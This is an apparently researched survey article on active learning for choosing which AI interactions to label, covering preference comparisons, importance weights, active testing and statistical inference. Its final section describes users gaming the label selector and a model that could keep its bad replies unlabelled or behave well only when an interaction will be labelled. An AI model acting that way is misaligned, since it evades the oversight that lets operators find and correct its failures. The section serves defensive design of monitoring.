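*Maximizing the efficiency of human feedback in AI alignment* (Chouliaras and Chatzopoulos, 2025) tests ways of choosing which pairs to compare, in a simulation with no language model. It simulates 100 items, each with a hidden quality score, and measures how closely the estimated scores correlate with the hidden ones. The comparisons are noisy, and two items of similar quality can tie.

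Their best method, Swiss InfoGain, adapts the Swiss system used in chess tournaments, where players with similar results meet in the next round. After each round, it estimates the chance p that one item beats another and prefers the pairs with the highest p(1 − p), which are the closest contests. It stops when no informative pairs remain, which took fewer than 2,500 comparisons on average. The Bradley–Terry model with random pairs needed more than 17,500 to outperform it, so Swiss InfoGain used about 86% fewer.

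Comparing closely matched items is useful in this simulation because the goal is to put 100 items in order and the program can compare the same items repeatedly. With 2,500 comparisons, each item takes part in about 50. Responses in a deployed system are usually new, and a reward model has to judge them from what it learned about other responses. The simulation doesn't include this kind of learning. Chouliaras and Chatzopoulos present their method as a way to assemble better training data, not as a replacement for reward models or active learning.

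A team running the tournament also has to wait for the verdicts of one round before setting up the next, so 30 rounds take about a month if verdicts take a day to return. With random pairs, the team can prepare all the comparisons in advance and send them to many graders at once.

### The savings side by side

The table gives each saving as the share of labels avoided, with the baseline that it refers to.

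| Study | Choice tested | Source of labels | Baseline | Labels avoided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Christiano and colleagues | Which two clips to compare | True score of the task | Random pairs | No figure; worse than random in some tasks |
| Dwaracherla and colleagues | Which two responses to compare | Simulated grader | Two ordinary responses, 30,000 labels | About 90% |
| Ji and colleagues | Whether to label | Existing preference data | DPO on all 62,000 labels | 48% with the model's own guesses; no gain from selection alone |
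| Asghari and colleagues | Which two responses to compare, plus online training | Simulated grader | Offline training, 200,000 labels | More than 90% for both changes together |
| *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning* | Which prompt to label | Existing preference data | Five other rules, including random choice | No figure; higher accuracy with the same number of labels |
| Chouliaras and Chatzopoulos | Which two items to compare | Simulated grader | Random pairs, 17,500 labels | About 86% |

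## When does random choice do as well?

Three studies compared selection with random choice using the same number of labels, and found little or no benefit from selection in at least some tests. They used different models, selection scores and sources of labels, so comparing them with the successful experiments helps narrow down why selection fails.

### An ensemble that saved no labels

*Uncertainty Estimation for Language Reward Models* (Gleave and Irving, 2022) used about 93,000 human comparisons between summaries of Reddit posts. The reward model had 417 million parameters and could learn from only 4,096 of the labels. To choose each label, the program drew 16 comparisons at random and picked the one with the highest selection score. Gleave and Irving tried uncertainty sampling, the variance of an ensemble's predictions, and Thompson sampling, which picks an ensemble member at random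 and takes the comparison for which that member predicts the highest reward.

None of the three did significantly better than random choice, either on new Reddit summaries or on summaries of news articles.

To find out why, Gleave and Irving needed the true probability of each verdict, which a single human label doesn't reveal. They trained one model on all the human labels and treated its predictions as the truth. They then trained ensembles on labels drawn from those predictions and checked whether the members disagreed most where the ensemble was most wrong. The rank correlation between disagreement and error was 0.25 with 3 members and at most 0.36 with 42, so disagreement explained no more than about 13% of the variation in error.

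A correlation of 0.36 between disagreement and error is weak but still somewhat useful. If both followed bell curves, the highest-scoring of 16 comparisons would have an error about 0.6 standard deviations above average, compared with 1.8 if the score were perfectly correlated with error. Poor uncertainty estimates may therefore not explain the whole result.

Gleave and Irving suspect the ensemble members were too similar. Each member began as a copy of the same pretrained language model with a new random final layer, then trained on a random half of the labels. Fine-tuning needs few labels because the model stays close to its starting point, but this also limits how much the members' predictions can differ. Gleave and Irving suggest starting from several separately pretrained models. Extrapolating from their results, they also think thousands of members might be enough.

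Label noise was another problem, because some comparisons in this collection were much noisier than others and the noise could hide what the model still had to learn. Identifying the majority view with 95% reliability takes about 65 labels when people split 60/40 on a comparison, but only three when they split 90/10. Uncertainty sampling is more likely to choose the 60/40 comparison. Even a model trained on the full collection agreed with people only 62% of the time, which left little room for one set of 4,096 labels to beat another.

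The comparisons may also have all been about equally informative, in which case no score could have helped. Gleave and Irving add that the experiment may understate how much selection can help, because the program could only choose among existing pairs of summaries, not create more informative ones.

### Chosen pairs against random pairs in online training

*Random Is Hard to Beat* (Lee et al., 2026) tested selection while a language model was learning from comparisons of its own latest responses. In each round, the model wrote several responses to each prompt, an AI judge compared some of the pairs, and the model trained on the verdicts with DPO.

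The random version picks pairs at random. The active version first picks the prompts with the highest entropy, meaning those where the model gives its own responses the lowest probability on average. It then picks the pairs of responses to these prompts with the largest reward gap. Both versions have the same budgets for labels and training.

Oh and colleagues trained four language models with 1.7 to 7 billion parameters and repeated each test three times. They measured the win rate, which is how often the judge preferred the trained model's response to one from the same model before preference training. The table shows win rates for judges from the GPT-5 family.

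| Judge | Language model | Training prompts | Random pairs | Selected pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | Qwen2.5-7B | General instructions | 54.7% | 49.0% |
| GPT-5-mini | Qwen2.5-7B | General instructions | 58.1% | 51.6% |
| GPT-5-nano | Qwen2.5-7B | General instructions | 53.4% | 49.1% |
| GPT-5-mini | Llama-3.2-3B | Harmlessness | 85.5% | 78.5% |
| GPT-5-mini | Qwen3-1.7B | Harmlessness | 85.1% | 66.4% |
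| GPT-5-mini | Gemma-2B | Harmlessness | 68.5% | 65.1% |

A win rate of 49.0% means that training on the selected pairs did not improve the model. With three weaker judges included, random pairs had the higher average win rate in 17 of 27 combinations of judge, model and prompts.

Selection's one clear benefit was that Gemma-2B collapsed less often during harmlessness training, meaning it was less likely to lose its general abilities while learning to score well with the judge. In one run, Gemma-2B ended up giving empty responses to every sampled prompt, yet its win rate with that judge was above 70%. Its average score on standard tests fell by 9.6 points under one judge and 12.4 under another when trained on random pairs, but changed by less than half a point when trained on selected pairs.

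This protection wasn't reliable. When Gemma-2B trained on general instructions with a stronger judge, it lost more than 9 points with either method. In one setting, Llama-3.2-3B lost 9.4 points with selected pairs but gained 1.1 with random ones. With only three runs per setting, one collapsed run can produce differences this large.

The active version took 181 seconds per cycle of labelling and training, compared with 9 seconds for random pairs, or 20.2 times as long.

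The experiment tested only one selection rule. Unlike uncertainty sampling, it favours pairs with a large reward gap, where the model is already confident about which response is better. If the model gives one response a 95% chance of winning and the judge agrees, the update is a tenth as strong as for a pair at 50%. The entropy measure also grows with the length of a response, so it favours prompts with long answers. The results are good evidence against this rule, but they don't show how well a rule that picks pairs the model is unsure about would have done.

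### A gain that disappeared with human labels

In *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences*, Zhou and Biyik (2026) trained small reward models on 12 simulated control tasks, such as walking and solving mazes. Each model started with 8 labelled pairs of movement clips, and the program then chose 60 more pairs to label from a pool of 150,000. A simulated grader labelled the pairs and got roughly 5% to 15% of them wrong.

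The researchers used mutual information as the selection score and compared five ways of estimating the uncertainty needed to compute it. They scored each method by the area under its learning curve, which is larger when the model learns to predict preferences sooner. Selection clearly improved three of the five methods. An ensemble of five networks gained the most, at 0.12, and the other two that clearly improved gained 0.04 and 0.03.

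Zhou and Biyik's own method, PreferenceEKF, tracks uncertainty in a small set of directions in which the network's weights can vary. Selecting which examples to label improved its score by only 0.01, which could be chance. Even with randomly chosen examples, it scored about 0.04 higher than the ensemble did with selected ones. An operator might therefore gain more from a better learning method than from a better way of choosing what to label.

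When Zhou and Biyik replaced mutual information with variance or entropy as the selection score, selection no longer helped either of the two best methods.

They then repeated the test with real preference labels from crowd workers, and selection didn't improve any of the five methods. All five also predicted these labels poorly, even with random choice. Zhou and Biyik think the workers had different preferences, which a method designed for a single person can't represent well. So the test doesn't show whether selection would work with one consistent human grader.

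### Which explanations hold up

Poor uncertainty estimates are the best-supported explanation for why random choice sometimes does as well. The networks in Zhou and Biyik's ensemble started from separate random weights, and selection helped them most. Gleave and Irving's networks all started from the same language model, and selection didn't help. Selection beat random choice on real human preferences in *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning*, where the trained part of the reward model was a single linear layer. That layer's uncertainty could be calculated directly from the labelled examples, without an ensemble.

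Larger models don't necessarily solve this problem. *RewardUQ* found that increasing model size brought diminishing returns on a measure that rewards confident correct predictions and penalises confident errors, and attributed this to overconfidence in larger models. Good calibration isn't enough either, since Gleave and Irving had the problem even though their predicted probabilities were well calibrated.

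Oh and colleagues suggest that strong pretrained models have little left to gain from selection, but this doesn't always hold. Asghari and colleagues also started from a pretrained model, and they learned much faster by choosing which responses to compare. Pretraining may hurt selection more by making the members of an ensemble alike.

Oh and colleagues also suggest that random pairs work well because a model's own latest responses are already so informative. But Asghari and colleagues compared the latest responses too, and random pairs did worse. How much selection can help in deployment depends on what share of interactions are worth labelling. If half would teach the model equally much and the rest nothing, a perfect selector could at most halve the number of labels needed. If only 0.2% were useful, it could cut the number by a factor of 500.

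Oh and colleagues used no human graders, so noise from human graders can't explain their results. Zhou and Biyik still found a gain when their simulated grader made random errors, although noise limits how many labels any method can save. Conflicting preferences may be harder to handle than random errors, but the crowd-worker test is too weak to show whether they are.

The time needed to compute scores affects whether selection is worthwhile, but not how many labels it saves. This time varies greatly between methods. Selection increased PreferenceEKF's running time by about 22%, from 9.9 to 12.1 minutes, while Oh and colleagues measured a 20-fold increase.

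### The break-even point

Selection pays for itself only if

labels saved × price of a label > interactions scored × cost of scoring one.

Suppose an operator could reach the same accuracy with 1,000 random labels a day or 700 selected ones. Selection saves 300 labels, but the program has to score all 100,000 interactions to find the 700. Gleave and Irving assume a person takes five minutes to make a comparison, which comes to $2 at $24 an hour. The table compares this price with two other assumed prices.

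| Grader | Price of a label | Value of 300 labels | Break-even cost of scoring one interaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Another AI model | $0.02 | $6 | $0.00006 |
| Person, five minutes | $2 | $600 | $0.006 |
| Expert, half an hour | $50 | $15,000 | $0.15 |

A score based on probabilities the model has already computed costs almost nothing, so it could pay off with a human grader even if it saved only a few labels. Generating ten extra answers per interaction, at 0.2 cents each, would cost $2,000 a day. All 1,000 random labels from ordinary graders cost the same amount, so this method couldn't pay off with them even if it made every label unnecessary. With the expert grader, it would pay off if it saved more than 40 labels.

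The 20-fold slowdown adds little expense when people do the grading. The active version used 172 extra seconds of computing per cycle, which costs 14 cents at $3 an hour for the processor. Saving one $2 label every 14 cycles would have covered that. The larger problem is that selection gave no consistent improvement. With a cheap AI judge, the extra computing could easily cost more than the labels.

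An operator can score fewer interactions by drawing a few candidates for each label, as Gleave and Irving did. Drawing 16 candidates for each of 1,000 labels means scoring 16,000 interactions instead of 100,000. But if only 200 of the 100,000 interactions are bad, a group of 16 contains a bad one only about 3% of the time. Even with a perfect score, the operator would then find about 30 bad interactions a day instead of all 200.

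The hardest number to estimate is how many labels selection will save. The operator can measure it by training one model on labeled interactions that the method selected and another on labeled interactions chosen at random, then testing both on the same separate random sample. This test also uses labels, so it makes most sense for a system that will run for a long time.

### Where selection should help most

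Selection should help most when uncertainty estimates are good, labels are expensive and useful interactions are rare. The evidence is stronger for some of these conditions than for others.

Better uncertainty estimates can improve the choice of which interactions to label, but they don't guarantee that far fewer labels will be needed. PreferenceEKF had the lowest calibration error of the five methods that Zhou and Biyik tested, yet active selection barely improved on random choice for it. It already learned quickly from random labels, which may have left little room for improvement.

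The argument for using selection when experts are expensive depends on the break-even calculation. A higher price makes each saved label worth more, but it doesn't increase the number saved. Neither Gleave and Irving nor Oh and colleagues tested selection with specialist graders, and Zhou and Biyik's human labels came from crowd workers. Experts might agree with each other more than crowd workers do, which would help, but we can't confirm that from these experiments.

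The evidence that active learning beats random choice is strongest for rare failures, and it comes mostly from content moderation. *A Holistic Approach to Undesired Content Detection in the Real World* (2022) describes a classifier that started with 6,000 labelled public examples and then learned from a live service's traffic. In each round, the program scored 500,000 samples and chose some for labelling. About 40% of the selected samples contained undesired content, compared with 3.4% of random ones. After three rounds, the selected samples had improved the classifier more than random ones in every category.

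At these rates, an operator who wants 1,000 examples of undesired content needs about 29,400 random labels or 2,500 selected ones. If labels cost $2 each and the operator selects all 2,500 examples in one pass over 500,000 samples, selection saves money if scoring costs less than about 11 cents per sample, and most scores cost far less.

*TAR on Social Media* (2021) compared uncertainty sampling with random choice and with picking the posts most likely to break a policy. Random choice found too few violations, while picking likely violations found too many similar ones to train the classifier well. With about 2,000 training documents, both other methods significantly reduced the total cost of review compared with random choice.

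These results are weaker evidence about kinds of failure missing from the first labelled examples. In *Active Learning for Finding a Needle in a Haystack*, Silcock and Löwe (2026) trained classifiers to find a class that made up about 1% of documents. They left some known subgroups of the class out of the starting labels, then compared eight selection methods with random choice. On news articles, almost every method found the missing subgroup.

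On hate speech, uncertainty-based methods recovered less of the missing subgroups than random choice did. A model may be confidently wrong about a kind of hate speech missing from the first labels, so these methods can overlook it. Discriminative active learning, which looks for documents unlike those already labelled, recovered 55% of the missing subgroups without significantly lowering the overall F1 score. Silcock and Löwe warn that overall scores hide these differences, so an operator could choose the method with the best F1 score and still miss an entire kind of failure.

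## What does selection do to the labelled data?

A selector that finds more failures also makes failures look more common than they are. Suppose 100 of the day's 200 bad interactions are among the 1,000 with the highest selection scores, and the other 100 are scattered among the remaining 99,000. The operator labels a random 500 from the top group and a random 500 from the rest.

On average, these 1,000 labels include about 50 bad interactions, compared with 2 in a random sample of the same size. The failure rate among the labels is therefore about 5%, while the true rate is 0.2%. The 5% mostly reflects how well the score identifies bad interactions. If a better score put 150 of the 200 bad interactions in the top group, the rate among the labels would rise to 7.5%, even though the system had not changed.

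### Correcting the count with importance weights

The operator can undo the distortion by weighting each label by one divided by its query probability. An interaction in the top group had a 500 in 1,000 chance of being labelled, so its weight is 2. One in the rest had a 500 in 99,000 chance, so its weight is 198. The 50 bad interactions labelled in the top group then count as 100. The labels from the rest include about half a bad interaction on average, which counts as about another 100 and brings the average total to about 200.

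To see why this works, let y be 1 if an interaction is bad and 0 if it isn't, let p be its query probability, and let Q be 1 if it gets a label and 0 otherwise. The interaction adds Qy/p to the estimate. This is y/p with probability p and 0 otherwise, so its average is p × y/p = y. This holds however the program chose p, as long as p is above zero and the program fixed it before seeing the label.

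The estimate is right on average but can be far off on any given day. A bad interaction contributes a variance of 1/p − 1, and a good one contributes none. With the selected labels, the total variance is

100 × (2 − 1) + 100 × (198 − 1) = 19,800,

and the standard error is its square root, about 141. In a plain random sample every weight is 100, so the variance is 200 × 99, which is also 19,800. (This treats the draws as independent. Drawing exactly 500 from each group changes the result by less than 1%.) The selected labels are therefore 25 times better for finding failures and no better for measuring how many there are.

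Nearly all the variance comes from the low-scoring group. On about 60% of days, the 500 labels there include no bad interaction and the estimate is around 100. On another 30%, they include one and the estimate is about 300, so the estimate is almost never close to 200.

### A better split for measuring

An operator who wants to know the failure rate should put more labels where the uncertainty about the total is largest. The standard rule is Neyman allocation, which gives each group a number of labels proportional to N × σ, where N is the group's size and σ is the standard deviation of the outcome within it. Here σ is √(0.1 × 0.9) = 0.3 in the top group and about 0.032 in the rest. The products are 300 and 3,145, so 87 labels go to the top group and 913 to the rest. *Active Testing of Large Language Models via Approximate Neyman Allocation* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) adapts the rule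 for language models.

| Labels on the top 1,000 | Labels on the rest | Bad interactions found | Standard error of the estimated 200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain random sample of 1,000 | – | 2 | 141 |
| 87 | 913 | 10 | 108 |
| 500 | 500 | 50 | 141 |
| 900 | 100 | 90 | 314 |
| 1,000 | 0 | 100 | No valid estimate |

A plain random sample would need about 1,680 labels to reach a standard error of 108, so the Neyman split saves about 40% of the labels, but it finds only a fifth as many failures as the even split. In the last row, the estimate would be 100 every day, so more days of labelling would not bring it closer to 200.

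The ideal split depends on the failure rates in both groups, which the operator is trying to find out. Labels from earlier days can provide rough values.

### Training on weighted labels

Selection can also lead training to the wrong model. Suppose an operator has two versions of a grading model. Version A misjudges 20% of the top group and 1% of the rest, or 1,190 mistakes a day. Version B misjudges 10% of the top group and 2% of the rest, or 2,080 a day. On the 500 + 500 labels, A makes about 105 mistakes and B about 60, so training that minimises unweighted mistakes on the labelled data would choose B. The weighted estimates average 1,190 for A and 2,080 for B, so A usually looks better. But the weights of 198 make the comparison noisy, and B would still look at least as good as A on roughly one day in eight.

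Beygelzimer, Dasgupta and Langford (2008), in *Importance Weighted Active Learning*, turned this correction into a method for streams. For each input, the program computes a query probability p from the input and the labels so far, then requests the label with that probability. It gives each label it receives a weight of 1/p, and training minimises the weighted loss. When no model fits the data perfectly, some earlier methods, including the disagreement rule of Cohn and colleagues, may never converge to the best available model, even with unlimited labels. Importance weighting removes this problem as long as no query probability falls below a fixed minimum, p_min.

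The guarantee weakens quickly as that minimum gets smaller. Over T inputs and a finite set H of candidate models, the weighted loss of every candidate is, with probability at least 1 − δ, within

(√2 / p_min) × √((ln |H| + ln(2/δ)) / T)

of its true loss. In the worst case, this means up to 2/p_min² times as many labels as ordinary supervised learning. The factor is 200 for a minimum of 10%, and about 78,000 for the 0.5% in the running example.

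#### When a small probability is safe

Low query probabilities do less harm if the program chooses them well. In the main version of the method, the program keeps every candidate model whose weighted loss is close to the lowest. For each new input, the query probability is the largest difference in loss between any two of these models, over all possible labels.

Suppose losses range from 0 to 1 and the remaining candidates' losses differ by at most 0.02 on some input. The query probability is 2% and the weight is 50, so the label can shift the comparison between two candidates by at most 50 × 0.02 = 1. The same limit applies to every label, however large its weight. Beygelzimer and colleagues use this limit to prove that the method never needs many more labels than supervised learning, without requiring a minimum query probability.

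The guarantee covers the choice between candidates. If all of them make the same mistake on an input, its query probability is zero, and the mistake is missing from every candidate's estimated loss. The ranking is still correct, but the operator can't estimate the winner's failure rate from the same labels.

A second version of the method replaces the full set of candidates with ten decision trees. Because the trees may agree by chance, it queries each label with a probability of at least 10%. On five standard datasets, it queried between 40% and 82% of the labels. Its error was within 1 percentage point of the error from training on every label on four datasets, and 3 points lower on the fifth, which had only 230 test examples.

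These experiments compared the method with training on all the labels, not with training on an equally small random set. As with ADPO, stopping early might have achieved part of the saving. The query rates were also far above 1%.

### Why the correction didn't help neural networks

Farquhar, Gal and Rainforth (2021), in *On Statistical Bias In Active Learning*, worked out the weights for a stored collection, where the probabilities change with every draw because each label comes from the cases that are left. For the m-th of M labels from a collection of N, the weight is

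1 + (N − M)/(N − m) × (1/((N − m + 1) q) − 1),

where q is the probability with which the program picked that case at that step. If the program picks at random, q is 1/(N − m + 1) and every weight is 1.

They then trained models with and without the weights. For linear regression, the weights helped a lot. Selection had favoured unusual points, which pulled the fitted line away from the bulk of the data, and the weights moved it almost back to the line they would have got by labelling the whole collection. For neural networks with about 80,000 parameters that classified small images, the weights made no difference or made the results slightly worse, even though the weighted estimate of the loss was unbiased and, in some tests, less noisy.

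Farquhar and colleagues attribute the difference to a second bias, which comes from overfitting. A flexible model fits its training examples better than new ones, so its training loss is too low. Selecting hard examples makes it too high. In the neural networks, the two biases partly cancelled, so removing the selection bias left the overfitting bias with nothing to offset it. Linear regression hardly overfitted, which left only the bias from selection.

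A model's flexibility also affects how much the weights on the examples matter. A straight line has to trade off errors on unusual points against errors on ordinary ones, so changing the weights moves the line. A large network can often fit both, and each example mostly affects predictions for similar inputs.

This suggests training a large model on the selected labels without weights, but using the weights when measuring its performance. The evidence for training without weights comes from small image classifiers. A reward model whose only trainable part is a linear layer might behave more like linear regression, although it can also overfit with thousands of features and few labels. Farquhar and colleagues expect the weights to help in most cases when measuring a finished model, because overfitting no longer offsets the bias.

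The correction was rarely used at the time. Of 15 highly cited papers that used active learning to train neural networks on images, two mentioned the bias and none corrected it.

### Regions that never get a label

Farquhar and colleagues show that if a region's query probability is zero, the weighted estimate is too low by the sum of the losses in that region divided by the total number of cases.

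After the shop shortens its refund period, its chatbot keeps giving the old one with 99% confidence. With 300 refund questions a day, the number of bad replies rises from 200 to 500 a day. If a fixed threshold excludes all refund questions from labelling, the estimate stays at 200 on average. The chatbot doesn't improve either, because its high confidence excludes the questions whose labels would contradict it. Anyone who knows which kinds of questions go unlabelled can also exploit the gap.

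If the refund questions instead fall in the low-scoring group of the running example, each labelled one adds 198 to the estimate, and the average rises to the correct value of 500.

Drift creates new errors in regions that were safe to ignore when the program last checked them. Mohamad, Bouchachia and Sayed-Mouchaweh argue in *A Bi-Criteria Active Learning Algorithm for Dynamic Data Streams* that drift also makes a biased training set more likely, because the set has to represent a changing stream. Their method combines uncertainty with a measure of how common each kind of input currently is, and it performed well against other stream methods on standard tests. However, a score that favours common inputs is less suited to finding rare failures.

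Importance weights correct for selection but not for the age of a label. A refund label from before the policy change might carry a weight of 198 and so stand for 198 replies that were correct at the time but would now be wrong. The operator has to discard or recheck such labels, and can't identify them from the query probabilities.

### Choosing labels to test a model

Active testing selects labels only to measure a finished model. *Active Testing* (Kossen, Farquhar and colleagues, 2021) points out that selection bias does more damage here than in training. If an operator tests a model on its hardest cases, the measured error will be too high.

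With importance weights, the best query probability is proportional to the model's expected loss on each case. If the program knew every loss in advance, a single label would give the exact answer. In the running example, the program would pick one of the 200 bad interactions, each with probability 1/200, and give it a weight of 200.

The best cases for testing are therefore not always the best for training. A reward model learns nothing from more labels on the two condolence messages, but its errors on such comparisons count towards its error rate, so a test has to include them. In one of Kossen and colleagues' experiments, mutual information, which ignores ambiguity that more labels can't resolve, did worse than entropy at choosing test cases.

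A model's own uncertainty can be a poor guide to its losses. For an image classifier trained on only 250 pictures of clothing, choosing examples by the classifier's own entropy gave a less accurate estimate of the loss than choosing at random. Some of the classifier's worst mistakes had almost no chance of selection, so they carried enormous weights when they were selected. A second model that estimates the losses independently can reduce this problem. The best one in this test was a random forest, a collection of decision trees, which needed less computation than the classifier and made different mistakes. In larger image tests with an ensemble as the second model, active testing needed between a quarter and a half as many labels as random choice. Kossen and colleagues also set a minimum query probability to limit the weights.

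#### Testing language models

In *Scaling Up Active Testing to Large Language Models*, Berrada, Kossen and colleagues (2025) reduced the method's compute enough to make it practical for language models. They put a few randomly chosen labelled examples in the second model's prompt and did not train it on later ones. Across four text-classification tasks, the typical squared estimation error was 32% lower than when the examples to label were chosen at random. Squared error is roughly inversely proportional to the number of labels, so the method needs about a third fewer labels for the same error.

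A model with 7 billion parameters could choose which cases to label for testing one with 70 billion. The method did badly in one case, which Berrada and colleagues traced to many wrong labels in the dataset. Wrong labels probably do harm because a confidently correct model gives a mislabelled example a tiny query probability. If that example is queried, it has both a large weight and a large apparent loss.

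Liu and colleagues, whose version of Neyman allocation came up earlier, found that importance-weighted active testing did no better than random choice on four sets of questions that models answered in free text. Measuring uncertainty by the meaning of the answers instead of their wording didn't fix this. They attribute this to the individual weights, which magnify every case where the second model has low uncertainty and the tested model is wrong.

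Their alternative sorts the questions into five groups by how much ten answers from a smaller model differ in meaning. It then draws at random within each group, with a number of labels proportional to

N × (√(s(1 − s)) + 0.75),

where s is the average share of the ten answers that agree with the most common one. The square root is never above 0.5, so a question in one group can be at most 1.25/0.75, or about 1.7, times as likely to get a label as one in another. In the running example's even split, that ratio was 99. Liu and colleagues report an average saving of 22.9% of the labels, so even this mild preference was useful. All the questions had known answers, and the number of questions in each set ranged from 198 to about 12,000.

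### Adding the model's predictions

An estimate can also use predictions for the interactions that nobody labels. Zrnic and Candès (2024), in *Active Statistical Inference*, average the following quantity over all cases:

f + (y − f) × Q/p,

where f is a model's prediction of the label y. The prediction supplies a first guess for every case, and the weighted labels correct its errors. The result is unbiased however bad the predictions are. The variance depends on (y − f)²(1/p − 1), so the best query probability is proportional to the expected size of the prediction error.

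They tested the method on opinion polls, census data and protein structures. The table shows approximate savings in labels at equal precision.

| Estimate | Saving over random labels without predictions | Saving over random labels with the same predictions |
|---|---|---|
| Approval of Biden's messaging | 85% | 25% |
| Approval of Trump's messaging | 70% | 25% |
| Link between age and income | 80% | 60% |
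| Link between two protein properties | 75% | 20–25% |

The second column shows the benefit of selection. For Biden's approval, a study that needed 1,000 random labels would need about 200 with predictions and about 150 with both predictions and selection, so most of the saving comes from the predictions.

Predictions help less when failures are rare and hard to pick out. In the running example, a model might give every interaction in the top group a 10% chance of being bad and every other interaction 0.1%. These predictions are correct on average, but adding them to the even split leaves the standard error at about 141, because each bad interaction has the same score as many good ones.

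The method also works on a stream. The program fixes the prediction and the query probability before it sees each label, and it can retrain the model between queries. Retraining matters when the model starts out poor. In a version of the poll test where the model began with ten labelled examples, selection without retraining did worse than random choice. With retraining, it needed about 30% to 35% fewer labels than random choice.

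#### Protection against a bad score

Concentrating labels on the top-scoring interactions is risky if the score stops working. If the top 1,000 contained only 2 of the 200 bad interactions, as expected by chance, the standard error would be nearly 200 with the even split, compared with 141 with random labels. The Neyman split concentrates labels less, so its standard error would be only 146.

For this reason, Zrnic and Candès mix the selection rule with uniform sampling, and on streams they weight the two equally by default. In *Robust Sampling for Active Statistical Inference*, Li, Zrnic and Candès (2025) choose the mixture using estimates of the model's errors. With accurate error estimates and enough data, the result is at least as precise as with either rule alone. The operator can also assume that the error estimates are somewhat wrong, which moves the mixture towards uniform sampling.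 They say bad scores can come from overconfident language models or from a stream that differs from the training data.

Coin tosses also make the number of labels vary. With the query probabilities of the even split, independent tosses could easily give 50 labels more or fewer than the planned 1,000. Skalnes and Oberst (2026), in *Fixed-Size Active Statistical Inference*, recommend a method that, in effect, redraws the whole sample until it has exactly the planned size. They prove that for large samples this method never increases the variance, and it can reduce the variance substantially when the predictions tend to miss in one direction. The method requires every query probability before the draw, so it suits a stored log better than deciding on each interaction as it arrives. They also found that a plain random sample can beat both this method and independent tosses when the predictions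 behind the query probabilities are very bad.

### Picking the best language model from a stream

An operator may only need to know which of several models to use. For this purpose, *Which LLM to pick?* (Turrin, Okanovic and colleagues, 2026) introduces Online LLM Picker, which works in rounds.

1. A prompt arrives, and every candidate model answers it.
2. The program treats each answer in turn as if it were the correct one and calculates how much the candidates' losses would vary. It takes the largest result and multiplies it by a number from 0 to 1 that measures its remaining uncertainty about which model is best.
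3. This product is the query probability, unless it is below a minimum that generally falls over time. In that case the program uses the minimum.
4. After a query, the program compares every answer with the correct one, divides each loss by the query probability and adds it to that model's total. Models with lower totals become more likely to be the best.

If all the candidate models give the same answer, the query probability is zero. This is safe for choosing a model, because a mistake that every candidate makes doesn't change their ranking. But, as with Beygelzimer and colleagues' method, the operator can't use the labels to estimate how often the chosen model is wrong.

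Turrin and colleagues tested more than 130 models on ten datasets, including arithmetic, grammar correction and medical calculations. To identify the best model every time, the program needed up to 71.67% fewer labels than the best of four simpler rules, including random choice. The saving tended to be smaller when the operator would accept a model close to the best. When a score within 1% of the best was enough, the program saved 22% to 65% of the labels on nine datasets and none on the tenth. With a tolerance of 2.5%, it saved labels on five datasets, made no difference on three and needed 20% and 28% more labels on the other two.

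Each test stream was a random draw from a fixed dataset, so the experiments don't show what happens under drift. The program adds up losses from the whole stream, so a model that was best for months could keep the lowest total loss for some time after a change made it worse. The method also requires every candidate to answer every prompt, which multiplies the computation by the number of models.

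### Labels that outlive the model

Labelled data often stay in use after the operator replaces the model that selected them. Records of correct answers still apply, but ratings of the old model's replies do not.

Even correct labels may cover the wrong cases. When a selector gives more labels to one group, it has fewer for the others. In the even split, the low-scoring group gets 500 labels instead of the roughly 990 it would get at random. If the next model performs poorly on interactions in that group, it has about half as many useful examples to learn from as it would with random sampling.

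The same problem arises when old labels are used to measure a new model. Suppose the new model has none of the 100 failures in the old top group but still has the 100 in the rest. The old labels and weights still give an unbiased estimate of 100 failures, but the standard error is 140, compared with about 100 for a random sample of the same size. This is because the weights suited the old model's failures, and the remaining failures are all where the query probability was lowest.

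*On the reusability of samples in active learning* (2022) points out that the correction is possible because the program set the query probabilities itself, so the bias in its selection is known exactly. The operator therefore has to store the query probability with each label, because it depended on the model and threshold at that moment and may be impossible to reconstruct after a few rounds of retraining.

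## What happens when someone chooses the inputs?

Most of the savings described so far come from streams that nobody arranged to influence the selector. In deployment, users decide what to send, and some may care which interactions get labeled.

A user can waste the label budget by sending interactions that score highly but teach the model little. If 1,000 of these outrank everything else on a given day, a program that labels only the 1,000 highest-scoring interactions finds none of the 200 bad ones. The user may do this by accident, since garbled messages and pasted contracts can also score highly.

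Someone who gets harmful help from a chatbot wants instead to keep those interactions unlabelled so that the operator never finds out. That user benefits when harmful interactions score low.

The model can also influence which interactions get labeled, because many selection scores depend on its confidence. If it is highly confident in its bad replies, they get no labels and training never corrects them. This can happen without any intent. In the ADPO experiment, the number of queries may have fallen partly because training on the model's own guesses made it more confident without making it more accurate. A model with aims of its own might produce the same effect on purpose.

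*Reliable Abstention under Adversarial Injections* (Edelman and Goel, 2026) cites work showing that correctly labelled inputs can be enough to make a learner misjudge a case that an attacker has chosen. Checking that every label is correct therefore doesn't remove the danger.

### What a random share guarantees

An operator can limit the damage by reserving part of the label budget, the random share, for interactions drawn at random from the whole stream. Suppose all 200 bad interactions score low. With no random share, the program never finds any of them. If half the budget is random, each bad interaction has a 0.5% chance of getting a label, and the program finds one a day on average, compared with two if the whole budget were random.

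The same reasoning works for any budget. With B labels for N interactions, purely random labelling gives every interaction a B/N chance of a label. If only a share ρ of the labels is assigned at random, every interaction still has at least a ρB/N chance, whatever its score, because selection can't lower it. On average, the program therefore finds at least ρ times as many bad interactions as purely random labelling would.

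The table shows the worst case, in which selection contributes nothing.

| Random share | Random labels a day | Bad interactions found a day | Chance of finding none in a week |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 0 | 100% |
| 10% | 100 | 0.2 | 25% |
| 50% | 500 | 1 | 0.1% |
| 100% | 1,000 | 2 | Below 0.001% |

When the score works well, this protection reduces the number of bad interactions found. Suppose the top 1,000 interactions contain 100 bad ones, spread evenly among them. Labelling all 1,000 finds all 100, while a 10% random share reduces this to about 90 and a 50% share to about 51. A random share also limits the importance weights. With a 50% share, no query probability falls below 0.5%, so no weight exceeds 200.

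The rule holds only if nobody who influences the inputs or the replies can predict the draw. Labelling every 200th interaction, instead of drawing 1 in 200 at random, could let a user who can keep count avoid those positions. The system also must not have access to the draw when it replies, or it could behave well only when the interaction will be labelled. The operator also has to reserve a separate budget for random labels, because a flood of high-scoring messages in the morning can use up a shared budget before the afternoon's draws.

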